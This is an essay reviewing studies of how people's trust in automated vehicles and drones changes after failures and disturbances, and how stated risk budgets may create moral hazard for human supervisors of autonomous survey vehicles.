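*Trust Dynamics in Human-AV (Automated Vehicle) Interaction* (Luo, Chu and Yang, 2020) tested whether people lose less trust in an automated vehicle when the cause of a failure lies outside it. Sixteen people each took four rides as passengers in a simulated city. A screen showed which way the car intended to go at each junction. The car failed to go that way at 15% of junctions on some rides and 40% on others. Half of the failures came from sensor errors and half from traffic jams or roadblocks, and passengers saw a message giving the cause. They reported their trust with a slider after every junction.

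| What happened at the junction | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Car went the intended way | +3.31 |
| Traffic jam or roadblock | −0.91 |
| Sensor error | −11.35 |

The difference between internal and external causes was large and statistically clear (p < 0.001), while the small drop after a jam or roadblock could be due to chance. Trust took between three and four uneventful junctions to recover from one sensor error. Based on the averages for all failures, trust would rise by about 1.9 points per junction on the more predictable rides and fall by about 0.6 on the less predictable ones. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that passengers trusted the car less when it failed more often.

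Passengers also lost more trust when a failure led to a longer detour, although this evidence is weaker (p = 0.046). Luo and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the length of the detour depended on luck rather than on how well the car had chosen. The supervisor of a survey vehicle could make the same mistake by trusting the vehicle less after an unlucky collision, even if the planner had estimated the risk correctly.

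Luo and colleagues suggest that designers could prevent a sharp loss of trust by presenting errors as externally caused, for example by blaming harsh weather for a sensor error. That is reasonable if the weather really caused the error. But if the sensor will fail again on a clear day, the explanation would keep operators' trust higher than the car's reliability justifies.

The distinction is also less clear for a vehicle with a risk budget. A strong current is an external cause, but the planner's error model is supposed to allow for currents. If the current pushes the vehicle much further than the model predicted, a message that mentions only the current leaves out the model's underestimate, which is what the supervisor most needs to know.

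### When people step in

*Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* looked at the moment of intervention itself.

In this 2026 study, participants watched an autonomous drone on a test rig and could trigger an emergency landing at any time while the researchers disturbed its flight. Stronger disturbances changed participants' decisions to intervene but hardly affected their reaction times. The researchers conclude that perceived risk played a decisive part and that participants seemed to have an unstated threshold for stepping in.

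Stronger disturbances make a flight more dangerous as well as more frightening, so the experiment can't fully separate perceived risk from real risk. Self-confidence probably mattered less than in the penguin game, because pressing a button to land takes no flying skill. A supervisor who had to steer the vehicle to safety herself might hesitate to intervene at the same level of perceived danger.

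A supervisor's unstated threshold for intervening could easily conflict with a stated risk budget. Suppose she allows a 5% risk for the mission, and a gust shakes the drone badly during a manoeuvre that the planner rates at 0.1% risk. If the gust crosses her threshold, she will land the drone with almost the whole budget unused. She may be overreacting, or she may have noticed something that the planner's model leaves out.

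Drivers respond to danger in a similar way. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) describes a route planner that accounts for the driver's trust. People were more likely to take over during riskier incidents. On the planner's route, they took over less and generally reported more trust. On the other route, trust fell sharply in the first stretch, which included an incident with a pedestrian. If a planner keeps trust high by avoiding such incidents, drivers may be more comfortable without learning whether the car can handle them. An underwater vehicle that avoided the narrow channel to keep its supervisor calm would also fail to reach the warm water.

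### Moral hazard

People who feel protected may accept more danger. A driver whose insurance covers every scratch has less reason to park carefully, a problem insurers call moral hazard. A stated risk budget might have the same effect. A supervisor who reads that her risk budget is 5% could choose a narrower canyon than she otherwise would, or pay less attention because the planner is designed to stay within the limit.

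Morris, Maddalon and Miner describe two forms of moral hazard in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center. A seller may hide a machine's faults and leave the buyer to bear the cost. More subtly, people who work with or near a machine may come to trust it to keep them safe, and so take more risks.

Their evidence for the subtler form consists of cases. Some of Waymo's self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, were so cautious that they waited a long time at junctions, and one driver reported illegally driving around one of the cars. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had spent 36% of the drive watching a television show on her phone. Investigators pointed to complacency about automation. Morris and colleagues argue that she had shifted the risk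 to the car because it had driven well until then.

Both cases have other explanations. The driver in Chandler may only have been impatient, and the operator in Tempe may have been bored. The remedy depends on the cause, because a bored operator needs a more engaging job, while one who thinks the car will keep everyone safe needs to know how often it fails to do so. Morris and colleagues ran no experiment and call their paper speculative.

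Shaw's results indirectly fit the objection that a stated risk allowance encourages operators to use it. If people intervene more when they have more to lose, they may intervene less when someone else bears the loss. But his participants had no such allowance. A direct test would give two groups the same vehicle and route, with a 2% risk, and tell only one group that the limit is 5%. If that group asked for more dangerous surveys or watched the vehicle less, the allowance would have encouraged them to take more risk.

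A risk budget creates moral hazard when the person who chooses the route does not pay for the vehicle, or when she takes risks that the planner has not counted. Spending the budget is not enough to create it, since an owner may be glad to accept a 5% risk for good measurements. Suppose the vehicle alone would fail on 10% of missions, and engineers arrive at 5% by assuming that an attentive supervisor prevents half of the failures. If the supervisor stops watching because the display shows 5%, the true risk goes back to 10% but the display does not change.

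Insurers respond to moral hazard with deductibles, which make the policyholder pay part of each loss. A research group could similarly charge the team that planned the dive for part of the cost of a lost vehicle. The Autosub3 expedition had a different safeguard. Scientists who wanted more missions had to ask the director who had set the limit.

Morris and colleagues also list changes to the car itself, though they warn that some may be impractical. A car could carry a warning sign, drive less cautiously or occasionally do something safe but unexpected, so that people stop assuming they know what it will do. They admit that people ignore signs they see often. Less cautious driving would create real danger to correct a false sense of safety. Unexpected manoeuvres would probably reduce trust whether or not the vehicle deserved it, judging by how Luo and colleagues' passengers reacted when the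 car left its intended route by mistake.

The planner in a vehicle with a risk budget rejects any route above the risk limit, however safe the supervisor feels. A penalty on risk below the limit also stops it from accepting more risk for trivial gains. These measures are only a partial solution because they don't affect how closely the supervisor watches. To account for lapses in her attention, engineers would have to calculate the budget as if nobody were watching and treat anything she catches as additional protection.
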